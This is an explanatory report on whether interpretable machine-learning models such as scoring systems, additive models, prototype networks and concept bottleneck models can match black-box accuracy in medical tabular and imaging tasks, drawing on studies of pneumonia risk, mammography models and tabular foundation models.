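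In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and nine colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when a complicated function determines the labels without any noise. The same applies when a simple model has to imitate an existing black box, because the black box always gives the same output for the same input. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) analyses such imitation by restricting explanations to functions below a set complexity, and notes that simpler functions may approximate the original less accurately. A simple model can still be as accurate as a black box without imitating it, so this is consistent with Rudin's position.

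Images are the main exception. Rudin considers image recognition noise-free, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Finding an obvious fracture on an X-ray is nearly noise-free too, but predicting cancer five years ahead, as Mirai does, is a noisy problem. Even so, the theory gives little reason to expect a short score computed from raw pixels to match Mirai. A single pixel has no medical meaning, and a short sum of pixel values is unlikely to approximate what the network computes.

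An interpretable model may not match a black box on structured data either. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a system that decided most donor-kidney cases with interpretable rules had a 9.1% higher average decision cost than a black box, mostly because of the difficult cases.

### The cost of finding the simple model

A good simple model may exist but be hard to find. Suppose a developer wants a score that uses ten of 100 yes-or-no inputs, each adding or subtracting one or two points. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such scores. For many kinds of sparse model, including rule lists and decision trees, finding the best one can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

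In practice the search is often manageable. Rudin reports that current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets. Billa found that one such algorithm took up to 100 times as long as an ordinary tree method, but a hospital that trains a model once a year can easily wait minutes instead of seconds. Billa also tried adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model, which improved accuracy but greatly increased the number of terms. With 20 inputs, adding all the squares and products increases the number of terms from 20 to 230, which leaves the model hardly interpretable.

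Some algorithms can list every good sparse tree for a data set, so doctors can choose the one that makes the most sense to them. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports further advantages of such a list. It stays valid under small distribution shifts, and if an attacker learns to fool one model, the hospital can switch to another without retraining. But each additional model the hospital publishes reveals more about the patients in the training data.

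Paying experts to construct meaningful features can cost more than computing. Rudin and her colleagues, for example, worked from free-text repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s when they modeled New York's electrical grid. A deep network can learn some of its own features, which saves this work but requires more data. A company may also have little reason to pay for the work, because it can't easily charge for each prediction once customers can calculate it themselves.

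A developer can get some idea beforehand of whether a search for a simple, accurate model will succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), also from Rudin's group, recommends first running several standard methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. The test takes little work but is not conclusive, since Semenova and colleagues also found data sets on which all the methods did equally well although the measured ratio was small.

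## How accurate are interpretable models on tables of data?

In a table of data, each row is a case and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or blood pressure. The main candidates for a simple and accurate model of such data are scoring systems, decision trees and additive models, which researchers have tested on hundreds of public datasets.

### Scoring systems and decision trees

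A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. The five-line rearrest score that Rudin gives as an example is one, and its risks follow the formula

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

Each extra point multiplies the odds (the probability of arrest divided by the probability of no arrest) by e, or about 2.7.

The easy way to build a score is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, but rounding can make the score much less accurate. If three risk factors each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, and a patient with all of them gets the same score as an otherwise identical patient with none. Newer algorithms avoid this by searching directly for the whole-number weights that minimize the sum of the model's error and a penalty for its size.

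Decision trees have a similar problem. The usual methods for building them choose one question at a time, taking whichever best separates the cases at that point. Suppose a drug harms only patients without a certain gene, and going without the drug harms only patients with the gene. If half the patients have the gene and half of each group take the drug, then half of those on the drug do badly, as do half of those not on it, and the same is true of patients with and without the gene. Asking about both the drug and the gene would separate the patients perfectly, but neither question helps alone, so the usual methods may choose an irrelevant one instead.

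An optimal tree algorithm compares whole trees instead. There are too many to check one by one, so it rules out large groups at once. Suppose each leaf adds a penalty of 0.01 to a tree's error rate, and the best tree so far has four leaves and an error rate of 8%, for a total of 0.12. If a partly built tree already has four leaves and its finished branches misclassify 9% of all cases, its total can't fall below 0.13. The algorithm can discard it and every larger tree that extends it.

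An "optimal" tree is optimal only for the training cases and the chosen penalty. GOSDT, an algorithm that finds such trees, accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so a developer has to replace an exact age with questions such as "over 65?". Billa found that GOSDT's trees were much smaller than those from the usual method but predicted slightly less well.

### Additive models

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, a generalised additive model (GAM) adds up its curves like this:

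ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is a baseline, and f₁ is the curve for the first feature. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used method for fitting the curves. It starts with flat curves and fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, using only one feature, such as age. It adds a fraction of that tree's output to the age curve, then does the same for each of the other features, and repeats the whole cycle many times. Adding small trees that correct earlier errors is called boosting. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, mix many features in each tree, which makes them black boxes.

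An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, to capture cases where the effect of one feature depends on another, as with the drug and the gene. A doctor can view each of these terms as a coloured grid.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted an additive model of this kind to the records of pneumonia patients, to predict who would die. They give enough values from its curves to work out a patient's risk by hand. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1, and a very low diastolic blood pressure can add as much. If all the other terms cancel out, two patients who differ only in age have these risks:

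| | Aged 45 | Aged 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.27 | +0.35 |
| Fever above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Very low diastolic pressure | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Risk of death | 38% | 54% |

Without the fever and the low blood pressure, the risks would be 8% and 14%. The difference in age always adds 0.62 to the total, but raises the probability by 15 percentage points for the sicker patients and 6 for the others. A doctor who reads the curves therefore needs to know that their values add up as log-odds, not probabilities.

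### The pneumonia case

This model's history begins with an American project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

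Another method in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to choose whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that lowered their risk.

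The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, for example by removing that feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. A network might also have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women received more intensive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but had weights that people could inspect and change.

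Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, with 46 features for each patient. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried the methods on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
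|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On this dataset, the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC, which would put them level with the best additive model. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each pneumonia AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. The differences between models are known more precisely because all the models were tested on the same patients, but the order of the top few could still be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the additive model was about as accurate as the black boxes, but weak evidence that it was better.

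The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but it was visible in the asthma graph. An expert can delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of predicted risk. But deleting the graph may not be enough, because related features such as wheezing may carry some of the same information. An expert who redraws it has to choose the new value without data, since few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment.

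The graphs also exposed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers say they believe the old neural network had learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk, and that nobody knew because the rule-based method had found no such rules. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for every normal result.

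Test accuracy would not have revealed the asthma problem, because patients with asthma also died less often in the test data. Correcting the model would make its score slightly worse. Caruana (2022) notes in a later talk that the uncorrected model is the right one for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

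An additive model can become too large to interpret fully. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to check one by one. A doctor could still sort the terms for a single patient by size. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the six largest terms were all drugs, most of them linked to chemotherapy. Together they added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. This ranking explains one prediction well, but a mistake like the one about asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

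### Comparisons across many datasets

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of interpretable additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Settings such as the depth of a tree can change the result, so they tried many for each method, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tables, though a black box could still be better on a particular table.

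A study by researchers at the business school INSEAD and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp used a stricter definition of interpretability. The researchers' summary, INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, describes interpretable models as having a few simple rules or parameters, because people can follow only about seven at once. Such a model could replace a black box without losing accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 classification datasets. The two studies are compatible, since a model with a curve for every feature can fit patterns that seven rules cannot.

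Neither result tells a hospital which interpretable model to choose. Billa compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, without any black boxes. Seven of the methods were classifiers, tested on 79 of the datasets by their F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged cases that have the condition):

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

In the screening example, precision is 64 out of 213, or 30%, and sensitivity is 80%, so F1 is 0.44. The model that clears every woman has an F1 of zero, despite its high accuracy.

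The EBM was slightly more accurate than the rest, and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats features as independent, did badly. The other five classifiers had no consistent ranking. Billa also tried to predict which method would be most accurate from properties of the dataset, such as its size and the share of positive cases. This hardly worked for classification but worked much better for regression, where the model predicts a quantity instead of a category. A hospital that needs an interpretable classifier therefore has to try several on its own data.

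One study did find a trade-off. Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities. They used rankings from earlier papers to order the types of model by how hard they are to interpret, then ordered the models within each type by number of parameters. Among the interpretable models, those that were harder to interpret tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Among the black boxes the correlation was −0.05, so extra complexity brought no clear benefit.

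Each step up the ranking of interpretable models went with a modest rise of about 0.004 in R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions. The study was of models that predict quantities, not categories, and a different ranking could change the result. Still, its main finding is plausible and doesn't contradict the others. A developer who moves from a short linear formula to a richer interpretable model may gain accuracy, and then gain little more from a black box.

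These benchmarks may also underrate interpretable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that most of the benchmarks use fixed datasets, so they don't measure the benefit when a readable model reveals faults in the data, as the pneumonia model did with the heart rates.

### Foundation models for tables

Black boxes have also improved. For years the strongest were boosted trees, which generally outperform deep neural networks on tables, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of black box. A developer trains a large network once, and hospitals or banks can then apply it to their own tables without further training.

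The best known is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which has 53 million parameters for classification and learned only from artificial tables. To predict whether a new patient will die, a hospital gives the model that patient's record along with the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The model turns each record into a list of numbers, compares the new patient's list with those of the past patients, and gives each past patient a weight. The predicted probability of death is the total weight of the past patients who died.

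TabPFN is a black box because the weights it gives past patients come from the network's internal comparison, and nobody can follow why it treats two patients as similar. A doctor could list the past patients with the largest weights, but the list would not explain why the network weighted them so heavily.

Prior Labs reports that its own model, TabPFN-3, beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours, on tables of up to a million rows. The company also reports that the strongest version leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena, a standard benchmark. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, means winning about 76% of comparisons. Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.1.

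Independent work supports part of the claim. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) tested eight foundation models on 171 classification datasets, eight of them clinical. They replaced half of each network's processing layers with a simple linear step, and the median loss in AUC was at most 0.002. After this change, the foundation model TabFM still outperformed tuned boosted trees. On a set of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 lost only 0.009 AUC when a single layer remained. Much of the networks' complexity is therefore unnecessary for these tasks, but a doctor still cannot follow a network with one such layer.

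Cannistraci and Vogt also call boosted trees highly competitive, but the comparisons they cite are from 2022 and 2023, before the current foundation models. The results they highlight for clinical data compare each network with a smaller version of itself. A hospital can't tell from those results whether a foundation model would beat boosted trees on its own records.

Additive models can narrow the accuracy gap with black-box models by learning from them. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted TabPFN to a dataset, used a post-hoc method to find which combinations of features most affected its predictions, and added those combinations to an EBM. The EBM's predictions don't depend on whether the post-hoc explanation was faithful. If the post-hoc method selects a useless combination, the EBM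 only gains a useless term, which a developer can see and test.

On small regression datasets, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63 out of six models by mean absolute error, the EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. Linear regression and a decision tree came behind all three. On average, the EBM beat XGBoost, an older black box, but not the newer TabPFN. The ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, and all these datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. Comparisons with older black boxes may understate the accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing an interpretable model, but it isn't yet clear by how much.

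### Do people understand these models better?

The benchmarks are based on the assumption that some types of model are interpretable. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with people in two public policy settings. They asked participants to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important feature, and say how well they felt they understood it. Participants could understand black-box models as well as interpretable ones, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

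Bell and colleagues suggest two reasons: supposedly interpretable models may be harder to understand than their designers assume, and extra information about a model may confuse people. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a German university's note on a separate study, likewise reports that an algorithm's supposed interpretability doesn't guarantee that users can understand it.

These findings are a reason not to choose a model by its type alone, but the two kinds of model still differ. Predicting a model's output is a different task from finding a dangerous rule in it. A doctor with enough time and training could find the asthma graph in the pneumonia model, because the graph is part of the calculation. The same doctor might feel that she understood a black box and still have no way to find the equivalent pattern in it. Many users have little time or training, and Bell and colleagues'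 results are most relevant to them.

Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the graphs EBMs learn for pairs of features are often too irregular for an expert to check against medical or other knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only a smooth hill or valley for each pair and limits the model to 15 pairs.

Models with simpler graphs are usually somewhat less accurate. On census data, the new model's AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.929 for an EBM with pairs. On a diabetes dataset, it was 0.824, compared with 0.831 for the EBM and 0.825 for plain logistic regression. On data about *Titanic* passengers, the new model scored 0.869 and the EBM 0.865, a difference well within the margin of error. A developer who wants graphs that people can check may therefore have to give up some accuracy, even when choosing only among interpretable models.

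### What a small average gap can hide

Many of the gaps in these comparisons are a percentage point or less, but as in the screening example, even a gap that small can matter when the outcome is rare. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died. If one model's accuracy is a point lower than another's because it misses more deaths, its sensitivity is about 9 percentage points lower (1/0.1086).

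The AUC can hide even more. It is an average over the patients who died, so a group's effect on it depends on the group's share of the deaths. Suppose that 5% of deaths come from a rare form of pneumonia. Then

AUC = 0.95 × (AUC for common deaths) + 0.05 × (AUC for rare deaths).

If a black box has an AUC of 0.86 for both the common and the rare form, and an interpretable model has 0.86 for the common form but 0.66 for the rare one, their overall AUCs are 0.86 and 0.85. An overall gap of 0.01 could therefore mean a gap of 0.20 for patients with the rare form. The interpretable model could also be better for the rare form and slightly worse for everyone else.

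Additive models can miss combinations of features that matter for only a few patients. The pneumonia model included only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, chosen by how much they improved its overall fit. A pair that matters a lot for one patient in 1,000 improves the overall fit very little, so this method will probably leave it out. An additive model with pairs also can't represent a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together. A black box can, but it may also fail to learn a pattern that affects so few patients.

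The benchmarks help little with this question because they rank models by an overall score for each dataset. Billa's F1 scores and the balanced accuracy that Cannistraci and Vogt also report give more weight to a rare outcome, such as death, but not to a rare kind of patient among those who die. Many of the datasets are also too small to measure accuracy on rare kinds of patients. For example, if a quarter of a 2,000-patient table is used for testing, the test set has 500 patients. If 10% of them die, only two or three of the 50 deaths would be from a form of the disease that causes 5% of deaths.

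## How accurate are interpretable models on medical images?

A single pixel in an image has no meaning on its own, unlike a column in a table. A mammogram reduced to 1,520 by 912 pixels contains about 1.4 million brightness values. If the breast lies a few millimetres further to the left, almost all of them change but the diagnosis stays the same, so a radiologist would learn nothing from an additive model's curve for one pixel.

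An image model therefore has to build its own features from the pixels, such as the edge of a mass. Deep networks do this, but ordinary training doesn't push them towards features that radiologists have words for. An interpretable image model needs features that a person can recognise or name, and a last step that a person can follow. Few models have both. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 review of 90 computer models for mammography, only one of which was interpretable by design.

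### Comparing a mass with stored examples

That model is IAIA-BL, from Duke University. It is a prototype model, which classifies a new case by comparing it with examples it learned in training. It works in five steps:

1. A radiologist marks a mass, and the software crops the image around it. IAIA-BL can't find masses by itself.
2. A deep network converts the crop into a grid, with a set of features for each small region.
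3. The model compares each region with its prototypes, which represent typical masses from the training data, and computes how similar they are.
4. The similarities give a score for each of three kinds of margin (the edge of the mass): circumscribed, which means sharply defined; indistinct, which means blurred; and spiculated, which means that spikes radiate from it.
5. A logistic regression turns the three scores into a probability p that the mass is malignant:

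ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁ × circumscribed + w₂ × indistinct + w₃ × spiculated.

The weight w₁ is negative, because masses with sharp edges are usually benign. The weight w₂ is moderately positive and w₃ strongly positive, because spikes are common in invasive cancers. A radiologist can redo this sum and judge for herself whether the prototypes resemble the patient's mass. But she can't follow how the network arrived at its measure of similarity, so IAIA-BL is less transparent than a five-line score.

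The training set had only 516 images. For 15 of them, a radiologist also traced the margin of the mass, and training penalised the model for finding strong similarities outside the traced area. This penalty is the main difference between IAIA-BL and its predecessor, a general-purpose prototype model called ProtoPNet.

### How IAIA-BL did at other sites

Moffett and colleagues tested both prototype models and a black box, VGG-16, on images from Emory University in Atlanta. All three models started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same Duke images, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the prototypes. The AUCs for malignancy were:

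| | Duke | Emory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | −0.10 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 |

One sentence in the paper gives IAIA-BL's AUC at Emory as 0.84, the same as at Duke. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper also reports an average fall of 0.12 across the three models, which matches the table. If IAIA-BL's AUC had not fallen, the average fall would have been 0.09.

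The black box scored higher than IAIA-BL at both hospitals, by 0.04 and 0.06. Rudin, a co-author of the paper, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, so the team had no obvious reason to understate IAIA-BL's accuracy.

To count individual errors, the researchers set each model's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke, then used the same threshold at Emory:

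| | IAIA-BL | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Duke: cancers missed | 6 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| Duke: false alarms | 18 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Emory: cancers missed | 1 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| Emory: false alarms | 65 of 76 | 43 of 76 |

A model that flagged every image would miss no cancers, so a miss rate of one in 27 has to be read alongside the number of benign images the model cleared. At Emory, IAIA-BL cleared only 11 of 76. All the masses in the study had been biopsied. If doctors had followed either model instead, they would have missed one malignant image, but VGG-16 would have cleared three times as many benign images as IAIA-BL.

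Part of this difference comes from the threshold. IAIA-BL gives many cases a probability close to 0 or 1, and the rule set its threshold at 0.03, so the model flagged any mass it gave more than a 3% probability of cancer. A hospital could use its own cases to choose a better threshold, but that would not change the AUC, which was also higher for VGG-16.

A third set of images came from iCAD, a company that sells detection software. At the same thresholds, IAIA-BL found 398 of 447 malignant masses and VGG-16 found 312. But the set contained only two benign masses, and both models flagged both, so the result can't show whether IAIA-BL was better at recognising cancer or just more likely to flag any mass.

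### Looking at the right place is not enough

Shortcuts such as chest drains and printed letters lie outside the diseased tissue, so Moffett and colleagues checked for this kind of shortcut by measuring how much of the area most similar to a prototype lay inside the box around the mass. The share was 94% at Duke and 100% at Emory for IAIA-BL, compared with 56% and 77% for ProtoPNet, which had no penalty for using areas outside the mass. The boxes at Emory were looser, which makes a high share easier to reach, but IAIA-BL clearly did not rely on the background.

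IAIA-BL still lost accuracy at Emory, most of all in identifying the type of margin, which is the step a radiologist would read. Its average AUC for that step fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory. For indistinct margins, the AUC at Emory was 0.50, so the model was no better than chance at picking out the masses that radiologists had called indistinct.

Some of this fall may be due to the labels, because one radiologist labelled every margin at Duke, several labelled those at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about margins. But biopsies determined which masses were malignant, so disagreement between radiologists can't explain the fall in the AUC for malignancy. Differences in equipment and patients are more likely causes. About 80% of the Duke test images came from General Electric machines, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines, and the Emory patients were younger.

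Moffett and colleagues conclude that the model stayed interpretable at the new sites even though it was less accurate there. Their conclusion holds for where the model looked, but a radiologist who uses the margin scores to check a diagnosis also needs those scores to be right. The prototypes might help her notice a wrong score, for example if a smooth mass appears beside a spiky prototype. The study tested the model without radiologists, so it doesn't show how often they would notice such errors.

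### A simpler version of Mirai

AsymMirai is a simpler relative of Mirai, the model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. Its developers first tested Mirai by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides matched. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention. Its predictions evidently depended on differences between the breasts.

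AsymMirai uses only those differences. A screening examination includes two views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. For each view, the model passes the left and right images through Mirai's own image network, compares the features at matching positions, and finds the small window where they differ most. If d₁ and d₂ are the largest differences in the two views, then

risk score = (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

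A radiologist can see both windows on the mammogram. The developers compared the two models on screening mammograms from Emory, with 16,314 women for one-year risk and 5,419 for five-year risk. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good:

| | Mirai | AsymMirai | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| AUC, five years | 0.71 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |

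In both comparisons, AsymMirai correctly ranks about five fewer pairs of women out of every 100 than Mirai. For five-year risk, its advantage over chance is about three quarters of Mirai's.

The developers describe the models' performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. For one-year risk, the intervals are 0.79 to 0.89 for Mirai and 0.73 to 0.85 for AsymMirai. But both models scored the same women, so the overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. The low p-values come from a test that accounts for this, and they show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

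The comparison may also favor AsymMirai, because its developers trained it on data from other women in the same Emory collection, while Mirai's training data came from elsewhere. For five-year risk, the gap between the models was 0.07 among African American women (0.68 for Mirai and 0.61 for AsymMirai) and 0.04 among white women (0.74 and 0.70).

AsymMirai achieved a much higher AUC for three-year risk, 0.92, among 183 women for whom it highlighted nearly the same place on successive mammograms. These women came from a group of 549 in which only five developed cancer, so the figure depends on at most five women with cancer. If one of five moved from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUC would fall by about 0.1. The developers also seem to have chosen the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after seeing how the AUC varied with it, which tends to exaggerate a result. Comparing 0.92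 with Mirai's 0.72 for all women is also unfair, because these 183 may be easier to rank. We would need Mirai's AUC for the same women to tell whether AsymMirai has an advantage.

AsymMirai's visible window can expose an individual error. In one 73-year-old woman who did not develop cancer, AsymMirai predicted a high risk, and its window lay in a view where the breast was badly positioned. A radiologist who saw this could have discounted the score. Mirai, a black box, also put her at high risk but gave no location to check. However, AsymMirai also makes some errors that Mirai doesn't. In another woman, one view left out a breast implant, and AsymMirai counted the resulting difference as risk, while Mirai correctly placed her in the lowest fifth for risk.

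AsymMirai's scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with Mirai's, so differences between the breasts account for only about half the variation in Mirai's scores (0.7² = 0.49), and AsymMirai is not an explanation of Mirai. AsymMirai also uses Mirai's image features, which no one designed to be readable. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) grouped small patches of mammograms by these features and examined the groups most associated with future cancer. Some showed dense tissue or specks of calcium, which are plausible signs of risk. Others consisted mainly of skin markers or the metal clips that doctors leave after a biopsy. A clip may indicate real risk, since a doctor was once suspicious enough to do a biopsy, but it would be a poor guide in a hospital that uses clips differently. AsymMirai's final comparison of the two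 breasts is simple, but it does not remove such features.

### Naming the findings before the diagnosis

Radiologists describe what they see before they give a conclusion. A concept bottleneck model works in the same order. One network, g, converts an image x into a score between 0 and 1 for each item on a list of named findings, or concepts. A second function, f, computes the diagnosis from those scores:

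diagnosis = f(g(x)).

If a doctor sees that the score for "bone spurs" is wrong, she can replace it with 0 or 1, and the model will recompute the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that she can also use such a change to give the model information it would otherwise lack, which she could not do by editing pixels.

How much accuracy is lost depends on the list of concepts. If the list leaves out a finding that matters, f cannot use it. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that these models often predict less accurately than opaque ones. IAIA-BL gives an idea of the loss on medical images, because its three margin scores serve as a very short list of concepts. Its last step has no score for the size of the mass, calcium deposits or the patient's age. Its AUC was 0.04 lower than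 VGG-16's at Duke and 0.06 lower at Emory, although a longer list might have narrowed the gap.

Researchers usually study these models with photographs of birds. The standard collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a model to identify the species using only 22 of these concepts, and it was correct in 47.6% of cases. A second model, which could also use 500 unnamed features that it learned from the images, was correct in 73.3%. With such a short list of concepts, restricting the model to them lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points.

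### When concept scores carry hidden information

The strict design doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis depends only on the named findings. Suppose a model gives spiculated masses a score of 0.91 if other parts of the image suggest cancer and 0.90 if they don't. A radiologist would read both scores as "spiculated", but the last step can learn to treat them differently. Researchers call this leakage. In the notation of information theory, a score Ĉ for a concept C leaks information about the diagnosis Y if

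I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality means that the score reveals more about the diagnosis than the true presence or absence of the finding would.

In some designs the concepts have almost no effect. Many recent models compute the concept scores by multiplying the image features v by a matrix A, then compute the answer by multiplying the scores by another matrix B. But

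B(Av) = (BA)v,

so the two steps are equivalent to a single step from the features to the answer. With enough concepts on the list, training can reach nearly the same result whatever their names are. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and such models still classified more than 85% of everyday photographs correctly. A list of findings beside each diagnosis would have looked like an explanation without being one. Adding a non-linear step before the concept scores prevents the two matrices from merging, although information can still leak through the scores.

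In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the accuracy on the bird photographs the concepts could explain. They gave ordinary classifiers the human labels for each photograph instead of the photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while published concept models often exceed 70%. The labels contain errors, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, but the gap is too large to attribute to the named concepts without further evidence.

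They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, a popular design, the score for the blurred part fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. The predicted species nevertheless changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The equivalent in mammography would be a "spiculated" score that barely changed when the edge of the mass was blurred.

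Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign, because no practical list of concepts is complete. A strict model also leaves part of the outcome unexplained, and it is less accurate. In the bird experiment, the model with 500 unnamed features still used the named ones. On average, 4.3 of the strict model's five most important concepts for each species were also among the other model's five most important features. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5 of their top five concepts.

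This agreement depended on how the researcher trained the model. During training, the model also had to predict the species from fully corrected concept scores, which encouraged it to keep using concept scores. Without this requirement, the overlap fell to 2.0.

A doctor is unlikely to correct every concept, though. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied the effect of correcting only some. They used lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected them one at a time in 512 random orders. Even with the special training, 91.2% of these sequences at some point raised the model's average error above its level before any correction. Adding a penalty for harmful corrections reduced the share to 51.4%. Most of the increases in error were small, and accuracy stayed at about 78% with either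 kind of training.

Correcting a wrong concept score can do harm because the last step has learned to combine the model's own concept scores with its hidden information, and changing one score produces a combination that was rare in training. Verghese and colleagues also proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the proposed conditions for benign leakage and still perform much worse after a correct change.

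Whether leakage is acceptable in a clinic therefore depends on how doctors use the concepts. It does little harm if they want only an accurate prediction and a rough idea of the reasons, but it is a serious problem if they rely on the concepts to find mistakes, because the leaked information can include a shortcut they can't see. A radiologist can't tell how much extra information is hidden inside a score labelled "spiculated". If the model instead keeps unnamed features separate and its last step is a weighted sum, the software can show how much of a diagnosis came from those features, and she can be more cautious when that share is large.

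### Connecting features to radiologists' reports

Labelling thousands of mammograms with concepts is expensive, but hospitals already have reports in which radiologists describe what they saw. In *Mammo-FM*, Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model for mammography on such reports and 821,326 mammograms from 140,677 patients at four American institutions. Mammo-FM has one network for images and another for text. Training moves each mammogram's features closer to those of its own report and away from those of other reports. The researchers then built new versions of Mirai and AsymMirai on these image features and trained them partly to imitate the original Mirai's predictions.

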